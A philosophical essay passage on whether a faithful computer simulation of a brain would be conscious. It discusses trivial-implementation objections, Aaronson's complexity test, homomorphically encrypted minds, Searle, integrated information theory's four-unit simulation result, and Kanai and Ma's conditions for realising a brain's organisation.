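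Some false implementations still qualify. Imagine a system with three regions, each of which records the full contents of all three at every step. Each region then contains the system's whole history, so we can map it to any value we like. The contents triple at every step and are about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps, so the system would outgrow the known universe before it had simulated one second of a brain's life. Chalmers still thinks the system shouldn't count as an implementation, even if it is only logically possible. He suggests that each transition might need a uniform causal mechanism, but leaves the details open.

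### The weighing scale

Mallah thinks even an ordinary weighing scale has this problem. Three separate places on the scale can hold weights of 1, 2 and 4, and each weight stands for a 1 if it is there and a 0 if it isn't. Together they give a binary number from 0 to 7, and the pointer shows the sum of the weights on the scale. We also have a list on which somebody has marked 2, 3, 5 and 7.

| Weights on the scale | Pointer | Marked on the list |
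|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | no |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | yes |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | no |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 7 | yes |

If we map the marked positions to "prime" and the others to "not prime", the scale tests for primes. Its parts are in separate places, and it gives the right answer for all eight combinations, so the objection about counterfactuals doesn't apply.

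The scale only adds, and the answer comes from which numbers are marked on the list. If 0, 1 and 4 were marked instead, the scale would test for square numbers. There are 256 ways to mark the list, so the same three weights can "compute" the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the numbers from 0 to 7.

We can also choose what the weights mean. Mallah points out that an empty scale could compute that 17 is prime. In the small version, let the absence of the 1 and the absence of the 4 each stand for a 1, and keep the original meaning of the 2. The empty scale now represents binary 101, which is 5, and a list with 0, 2, 6 and 7 marked gives the right answer every time.

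An engineer could easily turn the original scale into a real prime tester by putting electrical contacts under positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 and wiring them to a lamp. The mapping then only has to pair a lit lamp with "prime", because the list of primes is now part of the machine.

### Limits on what a part may reveal

Mallah's solution is to limit the information available in the physical state that we map to each part of a computation. He has two rules:

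1. That physical state, together with knowledge of how the system works, must not reveal the earlier values that produced the part's value, except as far as the value itself reveals them.
2. It must not reveal the values of the other parts at the same time.

When the pointer is at 5, we can tell that the weights of 1 and 4 are on the scale and the weight of 2 isn't. The computed value, "prime", leaves four possibilities open. The pointer therefore reveals too much about the earlier values, so the scale doesn't test for primes. If we map the pointer to the sum instead, the value 5 reveals as much as the pointer does, so the scale does add, which is the right result. A lit lamp doesn't show which of the four numbers is on the scale, so the lamp does pass as a prime tester.

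The ban on revealing other parts is meant to stop a different trick. Suppose a knob has eight notches, and a lamp comes on when the knob is in any of the upper four. If the upper notches are labeled with the binary codes for 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the lower ones with the codes for 0, 1, 4 and 6, the lamp appears to test whether a three-bit number is prime. The lamp doesn't reveal more about the earlier bits than it should, but the three bits aren't really separate, because a single notch reveals all of them.

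The clock and dial also fail, since anyone who can see them can work out every part's past and present values. The system that copies everything everywhere fails too.

As they stand, the rules exclude some good implementations. On a screen with one lit pixel, the pixel's row and column seem independent, but they break the rules because both depend on the same set of pixels. Mallah makes an exception here because swapping the columns around would never change the row. Ordinary electronics might also fail, because a slightly high voltage could reveal which earlier signals produced it, even though the circuit responds to it as a 1. He therefore allows a range of neighbouring physical values to count as a single value if they all have the same meaning. The prime-testing scale is still excluded, because 5 has no marked neighbour and so still reveals the weights.

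A few odd cases remain, such as a clock that only moves forward but still counts as a one-bit oscillator if we call the odd seconds 1 and the even seconds 0. Mallah thinks this is harmless because that bit can't feed into a further non-trivial step unless something in the system actually alternates.

Kanai and Ma deal with the same loophole by requiring more than implementation. They say a system intrinsically realises a computation only if the differences between the mapping's groups of states also affect how the system itself behaves. The bare scale behaves the same way at 2, 3, 5 and 7 as it does elsewhere. Once the contacts are in place, the lamp comes on only at those numbers. Mallah's rules are easier to apply to a particular machine, but Kanai and Ma's definition better explains why the reading of the bare scale is a cheat.

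### Whether the system saves any work

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. Under the laws of physics, each initial state of the water leads to a final state. We can therefore match the waterfall to any chess program by suitably labeling the initial states as chess positions and the final states as moves.

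Aaronson imagines trying to use a waterfall to play chess. We would have to translate a chess position into an initial state of the water, wait, and translate the final state back into a good move. He thinks the translation would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that any chess program that uses the waterfall could be replaced by one that doesn't, plays equally well, and needs about the same time and memory.

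Aaronson bases his proposal on a precaution that computer scientists already take. To show that one problem is at least as hard as another, they translate the second into the first. If the translator is powerful enough to solve the second problem unaided, the translation shows nothing about the first, so they restrict the translator to weaker methods. He suggests the same restriction for claims that two physical processes carry out equivalent computations.

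The prime-testing scale does badly on this test. Once the pointer has reached 5, we still have to find out whether 5 is prime, which was the original question. *The cacophony hypothesis* applies the idea to people. We could interpret a pebble as a simulation of your friend Alice, but we would need a mapping to look up her favourite ice cream in it, and nobody could write that mapping without running the real simulation first.

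If a system saves work, we should treat that as evidence that the structure is in the system and not in the mapping, but not as the definition of computing. A lookup table saves a great deal of work because it already contains the answers, so the test can't replace the case against tables. The test also measures how useful a system would be to somebody else, and if Simone is conscious, she is conscious whether or not anyone finds her brain useful.

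Another worry is that complexity theory describes how the work grows as problems get larger, while one simulated life is a single finite problem. Aaronson discusses a similar worry about chess on an ordinary board, where perfect play would take a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60. He replies that results about growth are usually a good guide in practice. That seems reasonable for the rock, because the mapping would have to contain every moment of Simone's life.

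### Losing a mind and supplying one

The simulation of Simone is quite unlike the rock in several ways. Before the simulation starts, its programmers can write down a key showing which stored values stand for which neurons. That key works whether the experimenters ask her about pain or about breakfast, and using it takes far less computation than running the simulation. If someone changes a stored value, the later values change as the model requires.

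The requirement of separate regions is harder to meet, because computers often move data around in memory, so a simulated neuron may have no fixed place. Chalmers suggests that the machine implements a more complicated automaton, which keeps track of the locations, and that a purely mathematical relation connects this automaton to the original one. Mallah similarly expects that if a machine runs one computation and that computation runs another, the machine runs both.

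To read the same run as a weather forecast for a fictional city, we would need a mapping that includes a weather model, not just a key. Even for a fictional city, a forecasting program has to turn different starting conditions into different forecasts, and nothing in the simulation of Simone responds to the city's air pressure. The weather model could make the forecasts without the simulation.

Shadows have the opposite defect. Reading a shadow in the natural way, as Simone's outline, takes almost no work and adds nothing, but it leaves out nearly everything about her, including her mind. A determined interpreter could instead treat the moving shadow as Putnam treated the rock, and assign one of her brain states to each new outline. As long as no outline came up twice, this would "recover" her whole mental life for that period, but it would work just as well with the shadow of a tree.

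The natural mapping loses the mind, and the elaborate mapping supplies it only by adding detail that doesn't come from the shadow. Switching between the two therefore doesn't help a defender of the shadow. The simulation has neither defect, so simplicio's shadow analogy and the complaint about weather forecasts both fail as objections to it.

### A simulation that nobody can read

Encryption makes the question harder, because a computer can run a program faithfully while its states look like noise. In fully homomorphic encryption, a computer works on encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple version, which handles only addition, hides each digit by adding a secret digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum. If the secret digits are 4 and 9, then 3 becomes 7 and 5 becomes 4. Somebody who knows neither secret can add 7 and 4 and keep the last digit, which is 1. The owner of the secrets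 then subtracts 4 and 9 from 1, wrapping from 0 back to 9, and gets 8, which is 3 + 5. Fully homomorphic schemes can run any program this way, not just addition.

Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, credits his former student Andy Drucker with the idea of encrypting a simulated brain. The LessWrong contributor jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues in stages that such a brain would be conscious even if nobody had the key:

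1. Suppose that an ordinary simulation of a brain is conscious.
2. Encrypting it doesn't end the experience if the key is nearby, since the encryption is just another layer of software.
3. Moving the key a centimetre further away makes no difference, so by repeating the step we can move it a light-year away.
4. Destroying the key at that distance makes no difference either, because nothing that happens there can affect the computer straight away.

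To support the claim about encryption, jessicata imagines a company that encrypts its simulated employees so that they can work without experiencing it. The employees might even write papers about consciousness. It would be odd if the company got all the work of conscious people without any consciousness, just by changing how the employees' states are encoded.

A critic can reject the argument at that stage by denying that encrypted states still stand in the right relations. The later stages are more secure, at least for anyone who thinks experience depends on what the computer is doing, because the computer does the same thing wherever the key is.

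The encrypted simulation and the rock both look disordered until somebody applies the right mapping, but the mappings differ enormously in size. The list that turned "yes" into "sun" was as long as the message, so it could supply the whole message. A practical encryption key might be thousands of bits long, far too short to contain Simone's mental life. If a key that short turns the noise into a coherent person who responds to any question, nearly all of her structure must have been in the computer already.

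That reasoning wouldn't work for the toy cipher, which uses a new secret for every digit. Somebody could claim that the secrets were 5 and 2, which would make the same sum 2 + 2. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) argues from a simplified version of homomorphic encryption that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from a particular person's. Functionalists would have a problem if one run could equally well be two different people. But when the key is short and the simulation is huge, there are far too few keys for any wrong one to be likely to produce a person.

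Losing the key also shows that the tests are ambiguous. Some short program still contains the right key and can read the simulation efficiently, but nobody may ever find it. The encrypted simulation saves work and passes Aaronson's test if such a program only has to exist, but fails if somebody has to be able to find it. An encrypted value may also carry traces of the values that produced it, and Mallah's rules don't specify whether a trace counts as revealing something if extracting it would take longer than the age of the universe.

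A contributor to a mailing-list discussion called *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* wondered how an encrypted mind could have access to its own states without the key. People have access to theirs without knowing the code that their neurons use. In an encrypted mind, one encrypted value affects another directly, without any part of the system having to decrypt anything.

jessicata argues that if the key is lost, the encrypted mind would still be aware of its own experiences, although somebody who knew the complete physical state of the universe couldn't work them out in any feasible time. jessicata sees three possible explanations: minds go beyond what reality efficiently determines, reality has more computing power than physics does, or reality contains information that physics leaves out. The last two would make strict physicalism false, and jessicata thinks one of them is probably right.

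A commenter on *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* objected that the state of the air and the light determines how a rainbow looks to someone, even if nobody could feasibly calculate that look from a list of particles. jessicata replied that the rainbow calculation was unlikely to be nearly as hard as breaking encryption, and that whatever explains the encrypted mind should also cover the rainbow. The commenter has the stronger argument. Breaking the encryption may be far harder than reconstructing a rainbow, but that difficulty concerns how much work an outsider would have to do, and the computer's physical state can determine what it is running however long the outsider takes to find out.

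## Whether a computer running the simulation shares the brain's causal structure

In a brain, one neuron releases chemicals onto the next. In an ordinary computer, the numbers that represent two connected neurons don't act on each other in memory. A processor fetches one, calculates its effect on the other, and writes the result back, repeating this for each pair of neurons in turn. Simplicio is objecting to this arrangement when he complains that the operations inside the machine have no physical relation to the atoms they represent. His complaint is harder to answer than the shadow analogy, because he grants that the simulation has all of Simone's information and that nobody is cheating with the code.

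The philosopher Claus Beisbart raised a similar doubt about Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. Beisbart thinks Bostrom has to assume that the hardware running a simulated brain is closely analogous to a brain. He accepts that the hardware is a physical model of the brain in some sense, but denies that its parts interact the way neurons do. He adds that people also use computers to simulate galaxies, and that it would be unreasonable to call a computer conscious just because it is simulating a brain instead.

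His remark about galaxies is weaker than his point about interaction. Computational functionalists think experience depends on the pattern of cause and effect a program puts the machine through, not on what the program is about, and that only one of the two programs produces the right pattern. The answer to his point about interaction depends on how closely the hardware has to resemble a brain.

### The Chinese room and simulated water

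Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for a mind. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. Slips of paper with Chinese characters come in, and the person looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes and passes them back. The replies look like those of a native speaker, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer only follows rules for symbols, and that following such rules doesn't produce understanding.

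The usual reply is that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. But Searle also considered a program much more like Simone's, which copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the computer with a person turning valves on a network of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse, and still concluded that nothing there understood Chinese. He thought the pipes copied the formal pattern of the firings but lacked the brain's causal power to produce a mind.

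Searle's water-pipe example is less persuasive than his rulebook example. A rulebook might be organised nothing like a brain, but the pipes have a part for every synapse, and the flow in one part changes the flow in others. Since the pipes have many causal powers, Searle needs to say which one they lack. Kanai and Ma answer the Chinese room in the same way. A room that only shuffles symbols may well lack the right organisation, but if the whole room had the same organisation as someone who understands Chinese, a critic would have to name something else it lacked.

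Searle also remarked that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anybody wet. Other critics make the same point about simulated furnaces, which heat nothing, and simulated stomachs, which digest nothing, and conclude that a simulated brain has no experiences. Kanai and Ma reply that simulated water may still do what water does inside the simulation, where a simulated body can float and simulated salt can dissolve. We notice that the water doesn't wet the computer because we are outside the simulation. Simone's experiences don't need to have effects outside the computer for her to have them.

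A critic can answer that the simulated body doesn't really float either, because the computer only holds a number for its height, which has stopped falling. The earlier paper *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), also by Ma and Kanai, concedes a similar point about photosynthesis. A graphics chip simulating a chloroplast, the part of a leaf cell that captures sunlight, doesn't respond as a chloroplast would when the light or temperature around it changes. The paper leaves open whether consciousness depends on its underlying chemistry in the same way.

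We therefore still need to know what kind of thing experience is. The comparison with water does show that a simulation need not be a duplicate, which in Kanai and Ma's terms would have to reproduce the relevant material as well as the organisation. They also distinguish simulating a system from realising its organisation. Whether a machine simulates a brain depends partly on how somebody interprets the machine's states, whereas whether it realises the brain's organisation is supposed to depend only on the machine. One machine could do both, so calling it a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

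### What living tissue might add

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Kanai and Ma list features that might matter on such a view, including metabolism, cell membranes, neurotransmitters and the work an organism does to keep itself alive. If a simulated neuron runs out of sugar, it dies in the simulation, but the chip that represents it keeps drawing current.

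*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes the stronger claim that consciousness requires physical identity and that computational equivalence can't provide it. Taken literally, that is too strict, because Simone's brain isn't physically identical to anyone else's, or to her own a year ago. The argument needs a list of the physical features that have to stay the same, and a reason for choosing them.

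The same paper argues that if consciousness has real effects on the physical world, no system whose behaviour is entirely computational could do everything a conscious person does. This argument works only if a computer couldn't calculate those effects, since a thermostat also has physical effects and we can compute them. In that case the simulation of Simone would go wrong somewhere, and it might not answer "yes" when the experimenters ask whether she is conscious.

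*From cacophony to hierarchy* identifies the assumption behind simplicio's starting point as the physical Church–Turing thesis, the thesis that an idealised computer could simulate any physical system as accurately as we like. This is much stronger and more controversial than the better-known mathematical thesis, which concerns only what a step-by-step method can calculate, and people sometimes move from one to the other without noticing the difference. If the physical thesis is false, a faithful simulation of the brain may be impossible, but even if it is true, we still have to decide whether the simulation feels anything.

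Kanai and Ma ask biological naturalists to say what causal role the living material plays. The material matters only if nothing else could play that role, in which case the simulation fails. The question is fair for anyone who thinks metabolism matters because of what it does for the brain. But a biological naturalist might think that experience just is a living process. To that person, asking for a role that some other material could fill assumes the functionalist's answer.

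### A four-unit system and its simulator

Integrated information theory gives the most exact account of what a computer might lack. It starts from features that its supporters find in every experience, such as unity and definite borders, and looks for their physical counterparts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, one requirement is that a conscious system have causal power over itself.

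The current version measures the integration of a group of parts with a number called φs. Roughly, you find the cut between the parts that least changes how the group, in its present state, affects itself. If some cut changes nothing, φs is zero. This happens when the group includes a clock that drives the other parts but isn't driven by any of them, because cutting off their influence on the clock changes nothing.

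A group is a complex if its φs is higher than that of every group that overlaps it, and according to the theory, only complexes are conscious. A second number, Φ, is the sum of the contributions of all the causes and effects that a complex's parts specify within it, alone and in combination, and of the relations among those causes and effects. Supporters of the theory take Φ to be the amount of consciousness a complex has.

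Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that digital computers would experience next to nothing, even while faithfully simulating human brains. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this on a system small enough to analyse. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe the test again and propose extending it to other kinds of computer.

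The system to be simulated, or target, has four units, P, Q, R and S, each of which is either on or off. Its transition rule covers all sixteen possible states. The computer has 117 on-or-off units and stores its program in memory, as ordinary computers do. It works like this:

1. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the present state of the simulation.
2. Other registers hold the target's transition rule, which serves as the program.
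3. A multiplexer, which is a kind of selector switch, combines the state with the rule to find the next state.
4. Buffer units hold the answer until a clock lets it replace the old values in the data registers.

The whole cycle takes eight updates, during which the data registers don't change. Apart from this difference in speed, the target and the computer go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run.

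| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole | above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | 1, with all four units | 24 small ones |
| Φ | high for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

According to the theory, the target has a single experience that is fairly rich for a system of four units, while the computer divides into 24 separate systems, each with almost no experience.

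Marshall and colleagues then replaced the target with another four-unit system, W, X, Y and Z, which follows Rule 110: each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The new target's causes and effects were organised very differently from the old one's, but the computer's complexes were as simple as before. Since an engineer could in principle enlarge the computer to simulate anything, Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

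The theory also allows larger units, each made of several components and perhaps lasting for several updates, if they give a higher φs. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still doesn't match the target when larger units are considered. The computer's units, as the theory defines them, don't correspond to the ones that do the simulating, and too much of the traffic between its parts must pass through bottlenecks.

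None of this means that silicon itself prevents consciousness. Marshall and colleagues think that neuromorphic computers, whose parts work in parallel somewhat like a nervous system, might have a large and highly integrated complex. The theory therefore differs from biological naturalism on which machines could be conscious. It also differs from the view that only present activity matters, because it predicts that silent neurons contribute to experience if they are able to fire.

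Nobody measured any experience in these two systems, so the conclusion that they would feel different depends on the theory being right. Its supporters point out that it explains why we don't seem to need the cerebellum for consciousness, even though the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex. The cerebellum's circuits work mostly in separate modules, so they are poorly integrated. The theory also inspired a clinical test in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. Marshall and colleagues call this test the most accurate clinical marker of consciousness.

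This is evidence that integration has something to do with consciousness, but it comes from comparing human brains with one another, or parts and states of the same brain. In all these cases, the neurons that carry out the brain's computation also act on one another directly, so the evidence can't show whether the integration has to be in the hardware or could be in the computation. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) distinguishes the theory's mathematics from its philosophy, and attributes the rejection of functionalism to the philosophy. Someone could therefore use the mathematics to study brains without accepting what the theory implies about computers.

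### Chalmers's causal patterns

Chalmers gives the classic argument on the other side. He thinks that experience depends on the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts, and that a computer running a neuron-by-neuron simulation has the brain's pattern. Each simulated neuron has a stored value, and each stored value is a voltage somewhere in the machine. When one neuron's voltage changes, the voltages for the neurons it connects to change accordingly. (His fading qualia argument, if it works, is a reason to think that preserving the pattern preserves the experience.)

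The parts don't need to be arranged in space as they are in the brain. Suppose you join nine cells into a three-by-three grid with twelve wires, one between each pair of neighbours. If the wires are long enough, you can put all the cells in a bag and shake it. The wires tangle, but every cell still affects the same neighbours as before, so by any test of cause and effect the cells still form a grid. This answers simplicio's complaint that the operations are scattered about the machine.

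It doesn't fully answer Beisbart, because a stored-program computer lacks most of the wires that even a tangled brain would have, and its processor does the work of each in turn. To show that the computer still has the brain's causal pattern, Chalmers needs something like Mallah's simulation principle, that if a system runs one computation, and that computation runs a second, then the system also runs the second. Applying the principle means treating the first computation's states as if they were physical states and its transition rule as if it were a law of physics.

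The four-state counter with a flashing lamp beside it is a simple case. Let h be the mapping that ignores the lamp and gives the counter's state, and let g be the mapping from the counter's state to "odd" or "even". Both mappings commute with the step, so for any state x of the machine,

g(h(next(x))) = g(next(h(x))) = next(g(h(x)))

The first step moves "next" past h, and the second moves it past g. The machine therefore implements the two-state flipper as well as the counter. The same reasoning applies to a computer simulating Simone, though it has more layers. The circuits implement the processor's instructions, the instructions implement the program, and the program implements the brain's transition rule.

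This is a proof for mappings that only have to commute. Mallah treats the principle as something a good definition of implementation should satisfy, not as an extra requirement. Stricter definitions may need more care. For example, the requirement of separate regions is hard to meet when simulated neurons move around in memory.

The 117-unit computer doesn't have that problem, since P′ stays in its own register. If an engineer resets P′ at the start of a cycle, the multiplexer selects a different next state, and eight updates later the simulated units have the values that the target's units would have had after the same change. The computer therefore passes the test that the recording failed. Findlay and colleagues could accept this, since they agree that the two systems are functionally equivalent, but they deny that this pattern is the one that matters for experience.

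A functionalist might add that neurons also need an intermediary, since chemicals have to carry signals across the gap between them. But each synapse serves its own pair of neurons, while the computer sends everything through the same multiplexer. It seems strange that sharing an intermediary should stop a simulated brain from feeling a toothache. Integrated information theory at least offers a reason, which is that the bottleneck prevents the parts from forming a unified whole.

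### Kanai and Ma's conditions

"The same pattern" is still rather vague, and Kanai and Ma try to define it exactly. Let B be a conscious biological system, which may include a body and surroundings as well as a brain, and let M be a machine. We begin by sorting the physical states of each into groups. The groups have to belong to the system itself, which means that:

- physical causes inside the system take it from one group to the next;
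- interventions change the system's behaviour in a regular way;
- renaming the variables makes no difference;
- we tell the groups apart by what they cause, and not by what somebody takes them to mean;
- the present group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group.

We then pair the groups in B with those in M, and do the same for the possible inputs, interventions and readouts. A readout is a part, or a combination of parts, that we could observe. M realises B's organisation if all these pairings are one-to-one and meet four conditions:

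1. M physically goes through the states and transitions, and doesn't merely contain a description of them.
2. For every state, input and intervention, M's next state is the partner of B's next state.
3. For every readout as well, the whole course of what we would observe in M matches what we would observe in B.
4. M has a counterpart for everything that belongs to B's organisation, including a body if the organisation depends on one.

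The second condition extends the earlier requirement that a mapping commute with the step. If h gives the partner of each state, and a′ and i′ are the partners of an intervention a and an input i, then

h(next_B(s, a, i)) = next_M(h(s), a′, i′)

Kanai and Ma then prove a preservation theorem. Let Q be some property to do with consciousness, such as being in pain, and suppose that Q depends only on a system's organisation in the sense just defined. If M realises B's organisation, M and B are alike with respect to Q. To see why, write K(B) and K(M) for the two organisations. Since Q depends only on organisation, some rule F gives Q from K, and F gives the same result for isomorphic organisations. K(B) and K(M) are isomorphic, so

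Q(M) = F(K(M)) = F(K(B)) = Q(B)

This follows almost immediately from the definitions, as Kanai and Ma say. It rests on how they define realisation and on the assumption, which they don't try to prove, that Q depends on organisation. They also leave open why any organisation should come with experience at all. They think a digital computer simulating a brain might or might not meet the conditions, depending on how its hardware and software are organised.

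Kanai and Ma think the theorem shifts the burden of proof, since anyone who denies that M is conscious must either name something missing from M's organisation or deny that organisation is what matters. This argument works well against someone who says only that simulated water isn't wet, but it has less force against Seth or Findlay and colleagues, who have already said what they think is missing.

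It is unclear whether even the 117-unit computer meets the conditions. The data registers seem to, since setting P′ corresponds to setting P. But an engineer can also overwrite the program registers, which changes the transition rule, and the target has no corresponding part. If we count interventions on the program, the one-to-one pairing fails. Kanai and Ma want the system's own organisation to determine which interventions count, but the program registers are as much a part of the computer as P′ is. A functionalist could reply that the target can be rewired too, and that we don't normally treat a system's wiring as part of its changing state. That seems reasonable, but it requires describing the computer at the level of the simulation, where the program is fixed, rather than at the level of the hardware.

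### Which units, and how many grains

Kanai and Ma think they disagree with integrated information theory mainly about these levels of description. Both sides agree that the structure behind an experience has to belong to the system itself, but they disagree about what its units are and whether a system can be conscious at more than one grain.

The causal structure we find in a system can depend on which units we choose. Take a circuit with two voltages, a and b, that swap at every step. If a is 3 and b is 1, then next a is 1 and b is 3. Each voltage's next value depends entirely on the other, so the two seem tightly connected. But we could instead describe the same circuit by the sum of the voltages, which stays at 4, and the difference a − b, which alternates between 2 and −2. Under this description the two units are independent, because changing one has no effect on the later value of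 the other.

Kanai and Ma object that when integrated information theory is applied to a computer, treating the hardware components as the units is itself a choice made from outside. The computer's own units might instead be combinations of components, such as sums and differences of their values. A machine that looks fragmented in one description might be integrated in another. They don't say which combinations would work for a real computer, and they accept that the theory could use such units too.

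Supporters of the theory have a partial answer. They have considered larger units and found that these didn't help. They also require every unit to have causal power of its own, which rules out building a unified whole from parts that don't really exist. But the larger units that Marshall and colleagues describe are things like logic gates and registers, each treated as a single unit. Kanai and Ma's combinations are more radical, and someone would have to show that such a combination exists in the computer and has the target's organisation.

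The other disagreement concerns exclusion, the principle that limits consciousness to the group and grain with the highest φs. Suppose that a simulated brain forms an integrated whole at the level of its neurons, but that some small circuit in the computer has a higher φs. If the circuit is part of the whole, then according to the theory the circuit is conscious and the simulated brain isn't. Without exclusion, both could be conscious. Kanai and Ma claim only that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false.

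Dropping exclusion wouldn't be enough for the 117-unit computer. The whole computer had a φs of zero, so it would have failed even without an overlapping system that scored higher, and its causal structure at coarser grains was still unlike the target's. A functionalist who accepts the rest of the theory therefore has to find better units first. Exclusion matters only if those units form a whole that overlaps with a group whose φs is higher.

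Marshall and colleagues defend exclusion on the grounds that experience has definite borders. You see your whole visual field, and you don't also have a separate experience of just its left half. But this shows only that your own experience has a border. If a smaller part of your brain had its own experience, you wouldn't expect to notice. On the other hand, giving up exclusion without replacing it could mean that every head contains many overlapping minds, such as one for Simone's brain and another for her brain minus one neuron. Kanai and Ma have no rule for choosing among grains, though they say they could add one.

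Functionalists also disagree about which level of organisation matters for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes at least five kinds of functionalism, each of which picks a different level. A computer could reproduce a brain's organisation at one of these levels but not at the next one down.

In 2026 a panpsychist argued on a forum that computers may well have experiences, but that these depend on physical events in the hardware, such as the electric fields in the chips, and needn't have anything to do with the program. On this view, a theory of consciousness should give us one rule for getting from any physical system to its experiences. A rule that applied to software would have to go from fields to voltages, from voltages to bits, and from bits to the program's variables, and might even have to include the engineering standard for storing decimal numbers. A rule that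 went straight from fields to experiences would be simpler, so we should prefer it.

The objection about number formats is weaker than it sounds. We need the standard to read a stored number as 3.7, but one stored value can affect another without anybody reading either, as happens in the encrypted simulation. It is also too early to say that the rule about fields is simpler, because nobody has worked out in detail which fields go with which experiences.

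The panpsychist also argued that engineers design digital chips so that small disturbances in the fields don't flip bits, so whatever the hardware might feel couldn't influence what the computer says. A commenter asked why a perfect simulation of a brain would still talk about its experiences. The panpsychist replied that it talks about them because it simulates a system that would, and that its real experiences don't correspond to its words.

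This answer is consistent. The fields in Simone's brain could help move her tongue, while in the simulation the numbers representing those fields do the same job. But if both versions of Simone say "yes", we can't tell from what they say whether the fields or the pattern matters.

Marshall and colleagues hope to program a neuromorphic computer to simulate a small target and then compare the causal structures of the two. The comparison could show that some hardware shares much more of its target's structure than the 117-unit computer does, but it would not settle whether the hardware would also have the target's experience. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both the biological and the functional camps overestimate what the evidence shows, and that we should remain agnostic. The people whose reports we rely on all have living neurons, direct connections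 between those neurons, and the brain's computation, so we can't learn from their reports which of these consciousness requires.

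## How much detail a copy may lose

Any brain model that people can build leaves out most of the brain. Supporters of uploading usually reply that this does no harm if the model keeps the relevant parts. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, one participant complained that this is true by definition. If an upload turned out to have no experiences, its makers could always conclude that they had missed a relevant part. A mapping that keeps whatever consciousness needs will preserve consciousness, but that doesn't help us decide which parts of a brain to copy.

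Another participant proposed a test. If somebody uploads you one day, and you remember the discussion and feel that you are aware, then uploads can have experiences. This would settle the question for an upload that was aware, but not for anyone else, because a good enough copy would report being aware whether or not it was.

The claim that a conscious copy must keep the "relevant parts" is circular, and can't be wrong about any copy, unless a theory names those parts in advance. Lamme's recurrent processing theory names the signals that return from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. Suppose one model of Simone's visual system keeps every neuron but drops these return connections, while another lumps neighbouring neurons together in hundreds and keeps the return connections between the lumps. If the theory is right, and is about the algorithm rather than the biology, the more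 detailed model can't see anything consciously, but the cruder one might. Under global workspace theory, the test would be whether each model still broadcasts information to many specialised systems.

Kanai and Ma suggest testing such theories in brains by disrupting the part that supposedly does the broadcasting and observing the effects on memory, reports, flexible control and the specialised systems. If the predicted effects don't appear, the theory is mistaken or incomplete. Applying results from human brains to a copy would still require a further assumption.

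### When a small error makes a small difference

The exact conditions for realising a brain's organisation, which pair off every state, input, intervention and readout, are too strict for noisy physical systems. Kanai and Ma therefore add a version for approximate copies. Let d_K be the distance between the organisations of a brain B and a machine M, and let d_Q be the distance between their experiences. The stability assumption is that there is a fixed number L such that, for all the systems under discussion,

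d_Q ≤ L × d_K

If the distance d_K between the machine's organisation and the brain's is less than ε, the distance d_Q between their experiences is less than Lε, because d_Q is at most L × d_K.

In an example with invented numbers, the distance between organisations is the share of interventions to which the copy responds differently from the brain. The distance between experiences is measured on a scale where 100 separates Simone's full waking experience from no experience, and L is 200. A copy that gets fewer than 1% of the responses wrong then has an experience within 2 points of hers. If it gets fewer than 10% wrong, the limit is 20 points. At 50% the limit is 100 points, so the result no longer rules anything out, including a copy that feels nothing.

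A sharp threshold would break the assumption. Suppose a system has full experience (100 points) if it scores at least 0.6 on some measure of organisation, and none if it scores less. Systems that score 0.601 and 0.599 are only 0.002 apart but differ by 100 points of experience, so L would have to be at least 50,000. For scores of 0.60001 and 0.59999, L would have to be at least 5 million. We can always choose a closer pair, so no fixed L is large enough.

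An existing theory of consciousness, integrated information theory, has the same effect through its exclusion principle. If one group has a φs of 5.00 and an overlapping group has 4.99, the theory implies that raising the second figure by 0.02 moves consciousness from the first group to the second.

Chalmers's argument that experience wouldn't vanish with the replacement of one neuron gives some reason to doubt that there are such jumps. But even without jumps, the result may not be useful. If experience rose steadily from 0 to 100 points between scores of 0.599 and 0.601, there would be no jump, but L would be 50,000. A copy would then have to match the brain's score to within 0.00004 to guarantee an experience within 2 points of the brain's. Even a sharp threshold wouldn't matter for copies that stay well above it, but nobody knows where the threshold would be.

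We also have to choose how to measure the distance between organisations. Kanai and Ma mention several possibilities, including differences in transitions, in responses to interventions and in the flow of information. They add that if tiny physical differences can greatly affect experience, the measure must include them.

A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay about recent fly simulations, gave the example of LSD, which can transform a person's experience even though a 100-microgram dose might put only about 1 microgram in the brain. Another commenter replied that the drug already has a marked effect on small groups of neurons in a dish. So the change is tiny by weight but large in how neurons respond, which seems the more sensible measure. But if we revise the measure every time a small difference turns out to matter, the reasoning becomes circular again and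 the result can never fail, so a theory also has to fix the measure in advance.

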